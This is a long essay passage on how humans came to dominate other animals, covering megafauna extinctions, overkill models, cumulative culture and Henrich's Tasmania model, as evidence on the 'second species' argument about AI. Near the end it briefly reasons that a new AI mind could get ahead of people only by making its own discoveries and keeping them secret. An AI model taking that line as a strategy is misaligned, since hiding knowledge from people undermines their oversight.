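If hominins took meat from other predators for long enough, some of those predators should have died out. East Africa did lose many predators. Cobo-Sánchez and colleagues cite an estimate that its carnivores lost more than 99% of their functional richness, a measure of how varied their bodies and diets were, during the Pliocene and Pleistocene (about five million years ago to the end of the last ice age).

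In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (2020), Søren Faurby and colleagues investigated why carnivore species died out. They used fossils to estimate extinction rates over the last four million years, then compared them with rainfall, temperature, vegetation and hominin brain size, a stand-in for cognitive ability. The extinction rate of large carnivores rose as hominin brains grew. It also tracked changes in vegetation, but not in rainfall or temperature.

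Correlations of this kind are hard to interpret. Brains grew over the period, grassland spread and large carnivores declined, and any two things that trend steadily for millions of years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Researchers also can't compare East Africa with an otherwise identical region that had no hominins. Comparing the timing of changes can rule out some explanations, as it did for rainfall and temperature, at least as Faurby's team measured them. But it can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well, as the team said of brains and vegetation.

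To separate them, the team examined where carnivores live in Africa today and how their diversity varies with vegetation, and concluded that the spread of grassland could not plausibly have caused the losses. This is a sensible second test, though it assumes that the extinct species responded to vegetation as today's survivors do. They suggested that hominins caused the losses by stealing kills, which deprived large carnivores of food they had used energy to catch. The evidence from DS fits this only if hominins reached carcasses early enough to take them nearly whole. The first part of the record is also awkward for the idea, because four million years ago hominins had brains about the size of a chimpanzee's, and the oldest known stone tools are some 700,000 years younger.

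If Faurby's team is right, hominins were reshaping the animal community around them well before *Homo sapiens* existed. Their ecological dominance would have been unintended and patchy, since leopards were still eating them.

### The thighbone from Casablanca

A human thighbone from a quarry in Casablanca, Morocco, was once treated as late evidence of carnivores eating people. Daujeard and colleagues described it in 2016 as about 500,000 years old. About 22 centimetres of the shaft survive, with tooth marks at both ends. A large carnivore, probably a hyena, chewed it soon after the person died, but the team left open whether the animal had killed the person or scavenged the body. Carnivores seem to have used the cave as a den, since it was full of fossil dung and gnawed bones, and none of the animal bones had cut marks.

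The date has since changed by more than a quarter of a million years. In *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026) dated the cave using the magnetism of its sediments. Sediments record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as they settle, and the field last reversed about 773,000 years ago. The team added 119 samples to an earlier 62 and found that the layers with human remains formed during that reversal. The younger dates had come largely from radiation damage in teeth, and the team now treats them as minimum ages because the teeth had absorbed so much uranium. In *Fossils from the Grotte à Hominidés, Morocco, and crossroads of human evolution*, the anthropologist John Hawks notes that the new date relies heavily on one method against several others, and says he would rather have a broad range that is right than a precise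 one that may be wrong.

The bone therefore can't support a claim about people half a million years ago, but it was never the only late case of carnivores gnawing human remains. Daujeard and colleagues list around a dozen sites across Europe and Asia where this happened during the last several hundred thousand years, including Neanderthal times. Direct evidence of people and carnivores fighting is scarce until the Upper Palaeolithic, when hunting carnivores became widespread. That period began in Europe more than 40,000 years ago.

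### Spears and bows

Good weapons appear late in the archaeological record, partly because wood rots. The oldest known wooden weapon is the tip of a yew spear from Clacton in England, about 400,000 years old. The best-preserved set of spears comes from Schöningen in Germany, where excavators found them among the butchered remains of many horses. Archaeologists long dated them to between 300,000 and 400,000 years ago. In 2025, Jarod Hutson and colleagues measured how far the proteins in fossil snails from the same deposits had decayed and revised the age to about 200,000 years, which would mean that Neanderthals made the spears.

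The first spear could be far older, but these finds suggest that hominins hunted big animals for a very long time with weapons that worked only at close range. Bows may go back more than 60,000 years in southern Africa, where small stone and bone points from Sibudu Cave look like arrow tips. In France, Laure Metz and colleagues (2023) identified tiny points from Mandrin Cave, about 54,000 years old, as arrowheads because many had broken the way arrowheads do on impact. The oldest surviving spear-throwers, hooked rods that lengthen the arm to throw a dart faster, are less than 25,000 years old.

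People with thrusting spears could already kill horses, so weapons that could kill from thirty metres mainly reduced the risk to the hunter. They let small parties hunt dangerous animals more often and with fewer injuries, which probably raised the number of kills a group could sustain year after year. The first large wave of extinctions roughly coincides with the appearance of these weapons, but this is weak evidence that they caused it, because Australia lost most of its giant animals and has no early evidence of the bow.

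### The loss of the largest animals

*Megafauna* are large animals, and researchers often set the minimum at about 45 kilograms. Fifty thousand years ago, every continent except Antarctica had many species of them, including mammoths in the north, elephant-sized ground sloths in South America, and *Diprotodon*, a wombat relative weighing more than two tonnes, in Australia. Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, counted 57 species of plant-eating mammal above 1,000 kilograms alive at that time. About 81% of those species have since died out, and the 11 survivors include the elephants and most of the rhinos. Across all mammals of 45 kilograms or more, at least 161 species disappeared.

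Svenning's team blames humans for the extinctions. One of the two main patterns it cites is that larger species were more likely to go extinct, while small mammals were almost unaffected. Climate change should also hurt small animals, since many have narrow ranges and specialised diets, and the team finds no comparable size bias in the earlier extinctions of the last 66 million years. Large species had also survived many previous shifts between ice ages and warm periods.

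The extinctions also happened at different times in different places, roughly following the spread of people. A single global change in climate would not produce this sequence. Many researchers put the main Australian losses between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when people were spreading across that continent. In the Americas, much of the megafauna vanished near the end of the last ice age, several thousand years after people arrived. Madagascar and New Zealand lost their giant birds within the last two thousand years, after settlers came. Africa, where animals had lived alongside hominins for millions of years, kept more of its large species than any other continent.

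Many specialists remain unconvinced that humans were the main cause of the megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review, classified 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024 by the main cause they proposed. Humans were the proposed cause in 82 papers, climate in another 82, and a combination of the two in 71, while about a third named no main cause. The split partly follows discipline. In ecology journals, 36% of papers favoured humans and 17% climate. In Quaternary science, which studies the last 2.6 million years through sediments, fossils and dating, 15% favoured humans and 31% climate. In archaeology, the field that looks for kill sites, 58% of papers named no main cause.

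These counts measure researchers' opinions rather than the strength of the evidence. A paper that dates one cave counts as much as one that compares six continents. The search also required the word "megafauna", so it missed work on single species that never used the term. The review's citation analysis suggests that a fairly small number of co-author groups shape much of the debate. Support for climate explanations peaked at 44% of papers between 2010 and 2014 and has since fallen to 28%, while support for mixed explanations rose from 19% to 35%.

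Studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly attribute the extinction of large animals to climate, while global studies overwhelmingly attribute it to humans, as do nearly all studies of islands. Scale may explain part of the disagreement. A study of one Siberian valley can show that the grassland turned to bog and the mammoths left, but not that large animals disappeared on other continents at other dates. A global study can find that broad pattern but may reveal little about what happened in the valley. Both explanations can be right, because a shift in climate could explain why a species shrank into a few refuges, and people could explain why it did not spread out again as it had after earlier shifts.

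Islands offer the best evidence on whether humans caused extinctions, because they come closest to an experiment. Island extinctions happened at many different dates, often long after the ice age ended, and tended to follow human settlement. But island animals were especially vulnerable because they had nowhere to go and often no experience of hunters, so the result may not apply to continents. Settlers also brought fire, dogs, livestock and rats, so hunting with spears may not have been the main cause.

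Critics have several good objections to the claim that humans caused the extinctions on the continents. The Australian record is patchy. Some species disappear from it well before people arrived, others have not been directly dated, and a few may have survived alongside people for tens of thousands of years in some regions. Archaeologists in the Americas have found butchered bones, weapon wounds and blood on stone points, but they still disagree about whether Clovis points, the best-known early American spear tips, were made for big game or for general use. In North America, hunters also spread so close to the end of the ice age that timing alone can't separate the effects of the two.

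People probably contributed to the extinctions, since climate alone does not explain well why large animals were hit hardest or why the losses happened at different times in different places. It is much less clear that hunting was the whole cause, or even the largest human cause everywhere, because people also burned land and competed with animals for food and water.

### How a few kills can be enough

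The *overkill* hypothesis holds that human hunting drove much of the megafauna extinct. Paul Martin gave it its modern form in the 1960s, proposing that skilled hunters swept through continents where the animals had never encountered humans. The hypothesis does not require small bands with spears to have slaughtered millions of mammoths, because a species will die out if its deaths exceed its births for long enough.

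Suppose a region holds 10,000 large animals whose numbers could grow by 2% a year without hunters, and hunters kill 4% of them each year. In the first year births outnumber natural deaths by 200, hunters kill 400, and 9,800 animals remain. The population goes on shrinking by 2% a year, so after *t* years its size is

*N*(*t*) = 10,000 × 0.98ᵗ

The population falls below 100 when 0.98ᵗ drops under 0.01, which takes ln(0.01) / ln(0.98), or about 228 years. Over that time hunters kill around 19,800 animals, an average of 87 a year across the whole region. Someone who hunted for 30 years would see the population fall by almost half, but the yearly drop would be one animal in fifty, which nobody would notice without a census.

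A larger starting population helps little. With a million animals instead of 10,000, the same rates bring the number below 100 in about 456 years, only twice as long. Breeding speed matters far more. If the population could grow by 20% a year, as some small and medium-sized mammals can, a loss of 4% a year would not reduce it. This offers a simple explanation for the size bias. An elephant is pregnant for nearly two years and usually has one calf, so elephant populations grow too slowly to absorb much hunting. Hunters who took the same share of every species would wipe out the largest ones, while small, fast-breeding animals such as rabbits would survive.

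The example assumes that hunters always take the same share, so that they kill 400 animals in the first year and only four a year by the end. If they killed 400 every year, the population would be gone in 35 years. If they lost interest as the animals grew rare and the yearly toll fell below 2%, the population would recover. Other predators often take a smaller share as their main prey grows rare, because they starve when it runs out. People can live on other food. Early hunters ate plants, fish and small game as well as big animals. Critics of overkill point to this varied diet, and it does count against the idea of specialised mammoth hunters. But it also keeps the hunters' numbers up while the mammoths dwindle, so they can go on killing any they meet.

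Humans could have wiped out species such as the mammoth without ever overpowering an adult, because a species dies out if too few of its young survive. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* describes models in which people mostly kill the young of slow-breeding species, and others in which they collect the eggs of giant birds. In a paper on Australia, Barry Brook and Christopher Johnson (2006) called the result "imperceptible overkill" because the hunters might not have noticed it.

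More realistic models support the arithmetic. John Alroy (2001), in *A multispecies overkill simulation of the end-Pleistocene megafauna mass extinction*, simulated people and 41 species of large plant-eater in North America. He assumed that the human population grew slowly and that hunters killed whatever they came across, without much effort. With no change in climate, the simulation correctly predicted whether a species died out or survived in 32 of the 41 cases. New Zealand's moa are a real example. They were flightless birds, and the largest weighed over 200 kilograms. Richard Holdaway and colleagues (2014), in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa*, estimated that moa were gone within about 150 years of human settlement, when the whole country probably had no more than a few thousand people.

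These models show only that hunting could have been enough to cause the extinctions. An overkill theorist can also fit them to almost any period of overlap between people and animals by choosing a suitable rate of loss. A net loss of 2% a year brings 10,000 animals below 100 in about 230 years, while a net loss of 0.1% takes about 4,600. Long overlaps in Australia or the Americas therefore count against Martin's rapid sweep, but not much against slow attrition. To test the slow version, researchers would need evidence of how many animals people killed, which the fossil record rarely provides.

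If something like this happened, people wiped out most of the largest land animals without being stronger than them or intending to, and lost a major source of meat as a result. The extinctions are therefore strong evidence that humans were ecologically dominant, but weak evidence that they had decisive power.

### Rats, flies and germs

The same arithmetic explains why people have done so badly against small, fast-breeding species such as rats, which no large city has permanently eliminated. If a rat population can triple in a year and people kill 60% of it, the remaining 40% multiply to 120% of the original number. People must kill two-thirds of the rats every year just to hold the population steady, and rats from the next street will move in wherever they succeed.

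Pests are easier to eradicate from isolated places. The South Georgia Heritage Trust cleared rats from the sub-Antarctic island of South Georgia by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters, and declared success in 2018 after years of work. The United States and its neighbours pushed the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh, out of North America and most of Central America. They released huge numbers of sterile males, so that wild females mated without producing young, but the fly was back in Mexico by 2024. Mosquitoes have evolved resistance to one insecticide after another, and the World Health Organization estimates that malaria, which they spread, still kills around 600,000 people a year.

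Humans have deliberately eradicated only two diseases: smallpox, in 1980, and rinderpest, a cattle plague, in 2011. Both had effective vaccines, and smallpox had no animal host. Most infections are harder to eradicate, and bacteria and viruses can evolve resistance to a drug or vaccine faster than people can develop the next one. Intelligence gives humans an advantage over pathogens, since no other species can make a vaccine, but that advantage falls far short of control and is smallest against organisms without minds.

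Humans therefore mostly dominate large animals that breed slowly, need a lot of land and are easy to find. These are also the animals people notice most, which probably makes human dominance look more complete than it is. Many of the species people most want to get rid of, including rats, cockroaches and head lice, have spread around the world with humans.

Humans also took a very long time to dominate large animals. The first widely accepted butchery dates to 2.6 million years ago, and roughly 98% of the time since then had passed when the major extinctions of these animals began, about 50,000 years ago. By then, *Homo sapiens* had existed for some 250,000 years with brains about as large as ours, and whatever changed in that time had more to do with how knowledge accumulated than with brain size. People then took most of the next 50,000 years to reach the last large habitable islands, and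 the moa disappeared only about 600 years ago, when Europeans were already using cannon.

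## Did individual intelligence or accumulated culture give humans their power?

Human brains reached modern size long before the great extinctions of large animals, and anyone who explains human power by brain size has to account for that delay. Many anthropologists think humans also needed *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and skills that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Their view challenges the second species argument's premise that humans prevail mainly through superior cognition.

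### The case against individual brilliance

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their power to accumulated culture more than to individual intelligence. He imagines dropping fifty colleagues and fifty capuchin monkeys into an unfamiliar African forest without equipment, then returning two years later to count the survivors. He would bet on the monkeys because, although the people have much bigger brains, hardly any of them would know which plants are safe to eat or how to light a fire without matches.

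Foragers and small farmers often know methods that work without knowing why they work. One of Henrich's best examples is bitter manioc, a South American root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but enough cyanide can remain to harm people who eat the root for years. An intelligent cook who judged each step by its visible results would probably drop most of them to save hours of work, and would slowly poison her family.

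David Chapman, a writer who trained as an AI researcher, uses this kind of evidence against the second species argument in his online book *Better without AI*. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. In his account, the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and a rise in innate intelligence almost certainly did not contribute to the industrial revolution.

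He is surely right about the industrial revolution, which transformed human power within about ten generations, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Scores on intelligence tests did rise during the twentieth century, but researchers mostly credit schooling, nutrition and health. He exaggerates about the earlier period, when humans were already doing things that chimpanzees have never matched. People had spears and fire long before they farmed, and more than 40,000 years ago they crossed the sea to Australia, where they probably helped to wipe out most of the giant animals.

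The delay shows that a modern brain was not enough, but it may still have been necessary. Because the brain stayed much the same between 1700 and 1900, it can't explain why people became more powerful over that period. However, it may explain why people industrialised and chimpanzees did not.

Older stone tools can't show whether individual intelligence or accumulated culture gave humans their power, because brains grew a great deal while the tools were changing. In Key's chronology, hominins were striking simple flakes by 2.9 million years ago, began making hand-axes about 1.75 million years ago, and began striking large flakes from cores in a planned, standardised sequence about 900,000 years ago.

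### Explorers without local knowledge

Henrich separates intelligence from culture by looking at capable adults whose own culture did not fit the place where they were stranded. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, who had crossed Australia from south to north, ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek on the way back. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker even though they ate plenty of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they probably grew weaker because they had missed part of the Yandruwandha method, which made the plant safer. Burke and Wills died, and King lived with the Yandruwandha until a search party found him.

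Sir John Franklin sailed from England in 1845 with two ships, and the following year the ice trapped them near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. In 1848 the 105 remaining men abandoned the ships, and none got home. The Netsilik Inuit had long lived in the same region on seals, caribou and fish. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel in the cold, and his small crew came through safely.

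Henrich chose these cases because they ended in disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often stranded people fail. Franklin's men also had scurvy and other illnesses, and an island that fed small bands of skilled hunters might not have fed another hundred people, however much they knew. Still, the cases are good evidence that intelligence does not quickly replace local knowledge. They are weaker evidence about what intelligence can do over longer periods, since people did work out how to live in the Arctic, probably by moving north gradually with skills that already worked somewhere slightly warmer.

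### Apes and two-year-olds

If humans were simply more intelligent than apes in general, young children should beat apes at every kind of mental task. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, the children should do better mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children of that age because they could already talk but had not yet been to school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks, which covered six areas. The average percentages of correct responses were:

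| Area | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks in the first three rows. On the social tasks, children averaged 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Chimpanzees even outperformed children at using a stick to reach a reward, with 74% of chimpanzees succeeding compared with 23% of children.

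Much of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from the social-learning score, which is based on only three trials in which the participant watched someone solve a simple but unobvious problem. Without that score, the gap falls from 38 points to 20, which is still large, while the physical tasks show no gap on average.

A more serious problem is that the humans were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Someone who credits general intelligence could say that a human who has barely started to develop already equals a nearly grown ape. The researchers would answer that children go on to outdo apes at physical tasks largely because they learn from their culture. But a test at one age can't show how much of the later gain comes from teaching and how much from a growing brain.

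The researchers themselves also raise the possibility that humans are distinctive because they can reason about causes they cannot see, including other people's thoughts. Children did better than both ape species on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before handling anything, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the food. That possibility would make social learning part of a broader reasoning ability, and the contrast between intelligence and culture would be less sharp.

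### Learning in chains and groups

Researchers can watch a miniature culture develop by replacing participants in an experiment and letting newcomers learn from earlier ones. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an early experiment of this kind, in which Caldwell and Millen asked groups of four to build tall towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. They replaced the members one by one, and later builders did better than earlier ones.

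In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) had chains of people weave or assemble baskets to carry rice. Some participants could watch their predecessor, some received lessons, and others could only examine finished baskets. Teaching produced sturdier baskets, but the amount of rice the baskets could carry improved just as much among people who saw only the finished product. Exact imitation is therefore unnecessary for some technologies. However, people can work out most of how a basket was put together by examining it, while they couldn't tell from a safe manioc cake that preparing it required a two-day wait.

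Larger groups often do better at technical tasks. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a study by Maxime Derex in which 366 male students watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one in a computer game 15 times. They worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and the bigger groups made better tools. When a team that included Henrich taught people complicated knots, chains of learners in which newcomers could learn from five people did much better than chains in which they could learn from only one. In a *Nature* story excerpted by History News Network, Henrich said "it's better to be social than smart" for producing complex tools.

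But Fay, De Kleine and colleagues got the opposite result with paper planes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). Their 543 students either built eight planes alone or joined chains in which each person saw one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the chains where people saw one plane. Distance hardly changed in the chains where people saw two or four, although they had better planes to copy at the start. People who worked alone improved by 1.38 metres.

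Differences in experimental design may explain the conflict. In the experiments that favoured large groups, learners could find out who had done best and ignore everybody else. Fay's students had to look at every plane, and they copied less accurately when there were more planes, perhaps because they could not keep so much in mind. A large population probably helps only when learners can identify the people worth copying.

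According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, people who repeatedly return to the same task greatly outperform groups with the same total learning time, because newcomers to a group spend part of that time learning what others already know. Outside the laboratory, however, no human lives long enough to invent metallurgy alone. The advantage of culture therefore depends partly on the shortness of human life, and a different kind of mind might not have that limit.

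Individual reasoning also matters. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared people to simple learning programs and found that human reasoning contributed a lot to innovation, yet groups still made objects more complex than any isolated person could make. Researchers disagree about how much understanding progress requires. In one experiment, chains of five people adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels improved, but later participants understood them no better than earlier ones. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* sets out the case of other researchers, who maintain that people need causal reasoning to develop technology over time. Both sides may be right about different technologies, since trial and error can improve a wheel with four movable weights but would take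 a very long time to produce a jet engine.

### How a population can lose a skill

A population can also lose skills it has accumulated. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models a skill, such as net-making, that each generation learns from the one before. In the model, all *N* learners try to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short, and the typical learner ends up worse than that net-maker by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. But learners guess and err in different ways, so their results spread out by an amount β, and a lucky few surpass the person they copied. The next generation then copies the best of these learners.

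A larger population helps because the best of many attempts is likely to be further above average than the best of a few. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. On that assumption, the best of *N* learners beats the average by β ln *N*. The long tail also lifts the average learner above the typical one by 0.577β. Adding these two gains and subtracting the loss in copying gives the change in average skill per generation:

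Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The population keeps its skill only if the result is zero or more, so it needs at least

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

learners. If α is seven times β, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 people. If α is nine times β, it is about 4,550. A modest increase in difficulty thus raises the required number more than sevenfold.

If β is 1 and the number of learners in contact with one another falls from 4,000 to 800, the average gain per generation in a skill with α = 7 drops from 1.87 units to 0.26. In a harder skill with α = 8, a gain of 0.87 becomes a loss of 0.74. The harder skill declines even though nobody has become less intelligent and everyone still copies the best person available.

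### The argument over Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's count, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. Archaeologists have also found signs that Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At one site, Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen about 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared altogether. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

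Henrich estimated that about 800 of the island's 4,000 people were effective learners, after excluding children, older people and, because men and women did different work, one sex. That is above the threshold for α/β = 7 and well below the threshold for 9, which fits a pattern of simple skills improving while harder ones vanished. But nobody had measured α or β for any real tool, so the fit shows only that the explanation is possible.

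Some archaeologists thought Tasmanians had sensibly given up tools they did not need. Henrich replied by comparing the Tasmanians with the Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego, who lived on similar foods in a colder place. The Fuegians had bows, barbed spears, nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes. Making one of their arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with peoples further north. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that such tools are useless on a cold, wet coast, though two places can differ in many ways besides the number of learners.

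Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's history of Tasmania and his model. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters, shell necklaces and canoes, all of which were harder. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull. If the bone points were the main loss, the model fails in the case it was built to explain, because it predicts that the hardest skills should be lost first.

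The critics also doubt that learners seek out the best person in the population. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents, and in Vaesen's simulations population size has no effect when children learn only from parents. Henrich had already calculated that learning partly from parents slows change but doesn't change the threshold. But his formula assumes that children copy their parents without error, since it gives no loss of skill when everyone learns only from parents. If children make as many mistakes copying their parents as copying anyone else, the threshold rises steeply.

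The importance of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes found that population size matters much less if complexity instead means how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. Henrich's model also does not allow for people making up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more.

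Comparisons between living or recently recorded societies give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. This pattern fits hunter-gatherers poorly. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, critics have pointed to small populations that maintained very complex technologies. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two found the predicted link, while four found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the risk of food shortages. Even the positive results could have another cause, because larger societies have more specialists, such as full-time blacksmiths,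 who can master skills that farmers have no time to learn.

Tasmania is therefore poor support for any claim about how many people a technology requires. The broader claim that humans rely on inherited knowledge does not depend on population size, and the manioc growers and the explorers still illustrate it even if Henrich is wrong about Tasmania.

### The abilities that culture requires

Defenders of intelligence reasonably reply that other apes have not built up anything like human culture, and that part of the reason must lie in their minds. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment in which Dean and colleagues gave children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with several stages. Only the children passed on solutions to the later stages.

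The difference between human and chimpanzee culture is one of degree. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box and everything needed to open it. None solved it in three months. After the team trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned to open the box. Wild chimpanzees may even have improved some techniques over generations. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reviews evidence from Christophe Boesch, who cites their methods for cracking nuts and digging out honey and termites. Boesch infers this history from differences between sites, not from direct observation.

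*Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that young children also did not build on earlier designs in an open-ended construction task. A toddler's copying skills are apparently not enough to advance technology. Wilks (2022) suggests that the abilities needed to benefit from a large population, such as choosing the best person to learn from or combining ideas from several people, may be unique to adult humans. If so, a larger population would not be enough for chimpanzees to develop a civilisation.

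Raising an ape among people is a rough test of what culture can do without a human brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her alongside their baby son, Donald, for nine months. Gua learned many household habits but never learned to speak. The Kelloggs thought Donald was the better imitator, and he picked up some of Gua's food calls. One case is weak evidence, but later attempts to raise apes in human homes also failed to produce anything close to a human adult. A human brain without culture would presumably do badly too, and Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

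Asking what share of human power comes from brains and what share from culture makes little sense, because each is nearly useless without the other. They probably grew together through gene-culture coevolution. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues argue that useful knowledge favoured brains that were better at learning and storing it, which let the knowledge grow further. The second species argument is right that superior cognition was necessary, but it is wrong if it relies on a lone genius working out from first principles how to rule the world, because the cognition that mattered most may have been an unusual talent for learning from others.

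### What a newcomer could inherit

A newcomer with that talent could learn from what people have already written down, so it would not have to repeat the three million years between the first stone flakes and the present. This makes Chapman's objection much less reassuring. If human power came mainly from accumulated knowledge, an AI trained on human writing starts with more of that knowledge than any one person could read in a lifetime, and the time humans took is a bad guide to how long the AI would need.

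Writing leaves a lot out, however. Franklin's ships carried more than a thousand books, but the men starved in a place where Netsilik families knew how to find food. A newcomer would have to learn unwritten skills by watching people, asking them or making its own mistakes.

It might also keep and spread knowledge far better than humans, who lose some of what they know whenever an expert dies or a student misunderstands a lesson. In Henrich's model, a mind that passed on its skills without loss would have an α of zero. The threshold would then fall below one, so even a single learner could keep improving its skills. But perfect copying also reduces β to zero, and then the formula gives no change. A thousand identical copies that draw the same inferences would preserve a skill perfectly without improving it. To improve it, they would have to try different things, find out which worked and share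 the results.

An inherited library would only bring a new kind of mind level with the people who wrote it. Chimpanzees cannot use human knowledge, but this mind's human rivals could use everything it had read, and they would also have the unwritten skills. It might get ahead for a while by combining fields that no single person has time to master. To stay ahead, it would need to make its own discoveries, some of which depend on experiments that faster thinking cannot shorten. Because people can copy knowledge in a way that they cannot copy a better brain, it would also have to keep those discoveries secret or make new ones faster than people could copy them.

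## Why have other clever animals not come to dominate?

Chimpanzees are much cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them. The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses this case to question whether human dominance over chimpanzees shows that the smarter species wins as a rule. Its author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern of the smartest animal in a region controlling the others or wiping out those that threaten it. AI Impacts makes a similar point with elephants and moths.

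Elephants would gain nothing by controlling moths, so their failure to do it is little evidence of what they could do. The leopard is the better example because chimpanzees would gain a great deal from a forest without leopards. A group in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains once took a leopard cub from its den and killed it, but no chimpanzees are known to have cleared their home range of leopards.

### What each animal lacks

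One answer is that these animals are clever enough but lack something else that technology requires. The usual candidates are a body part that can shape materials, access to fire (which means living on land), long lives in which old and young overlap, and copying accurate enough to keep a skill from dying out.

| Animal | Grip | Fire | Long, overlapping lives | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Hands | Possible with help | Yes | Less faithful than children's |
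| Elephants | One trunk | Untested | Yes | Little tested |
| Toothed whales | Mouth only | Impossible under water | Yes | Good, especially for sounds |
| Octopuses | Eight arms | Impossible under water | No | Disputed |
| Crows and parrots | Beak and feet | Untested | Yes | Good for sounds, less clear for tools |

Apes have nearly everything on the list. Kanzi, the bonobo that carried stone flakes in his mouth, even learned to light a fire with matches that people gave him. Apes fall short in copying, which is also the best-tested explanation. In puzzle-box experiments, children pass on the solutions to later stages and chimpanzees do not. But copying only preserves a skill that somebody has already invented, and nobody knows whether apes that copied perfectly would invent enough to dominate. One commenter on the forum essay therefore goes too far in concluding that humans and chimpanzees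 differ only in imitation and have virtually the same individual intelligence.

An elephant's trunk is strong and precise, but an elephant has only one, which makes it hard to hold a stone still while striking it with another stone. One commenter guesses that elephants and killer whales have culture but lack the anatomy to discover fire and farming. The claim about elephants is conjecture, because nobody has shown what they could do with their trunks after a few thousand years of practice.

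Toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins and killer whales, are more obviously limited because their flippers cannot shape tools and fire cannot burn under water. Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, use sponges as foraging tools, and Ducatez (2020) cites evidence that they were more likely than other dolphins to survive a heatwave there. However, they find the sponges ready-made. The idea that a marine species could not develop advanced technology without fire is conjecture.

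Octopuses can handle objects with their arms, and some carry coconut shells to hide in. But most live only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young have no parent to learn from. Their short lives are well documented, but nobody has tested whether octopuses that lived longer would develop traditions.

Birds are harder to explain. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, 2024) reports that several groups of birds perform about as well as great apes across a range of mental tasks. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and large parrots can live for decades. A flying animal has to stay light, which probably limits the tools it can carry and the force it can apply with them. Fire may be less of an obstacle, since people in northern Australia report that kites carry burning sticks to new patches of grass and catch the animals that flee.

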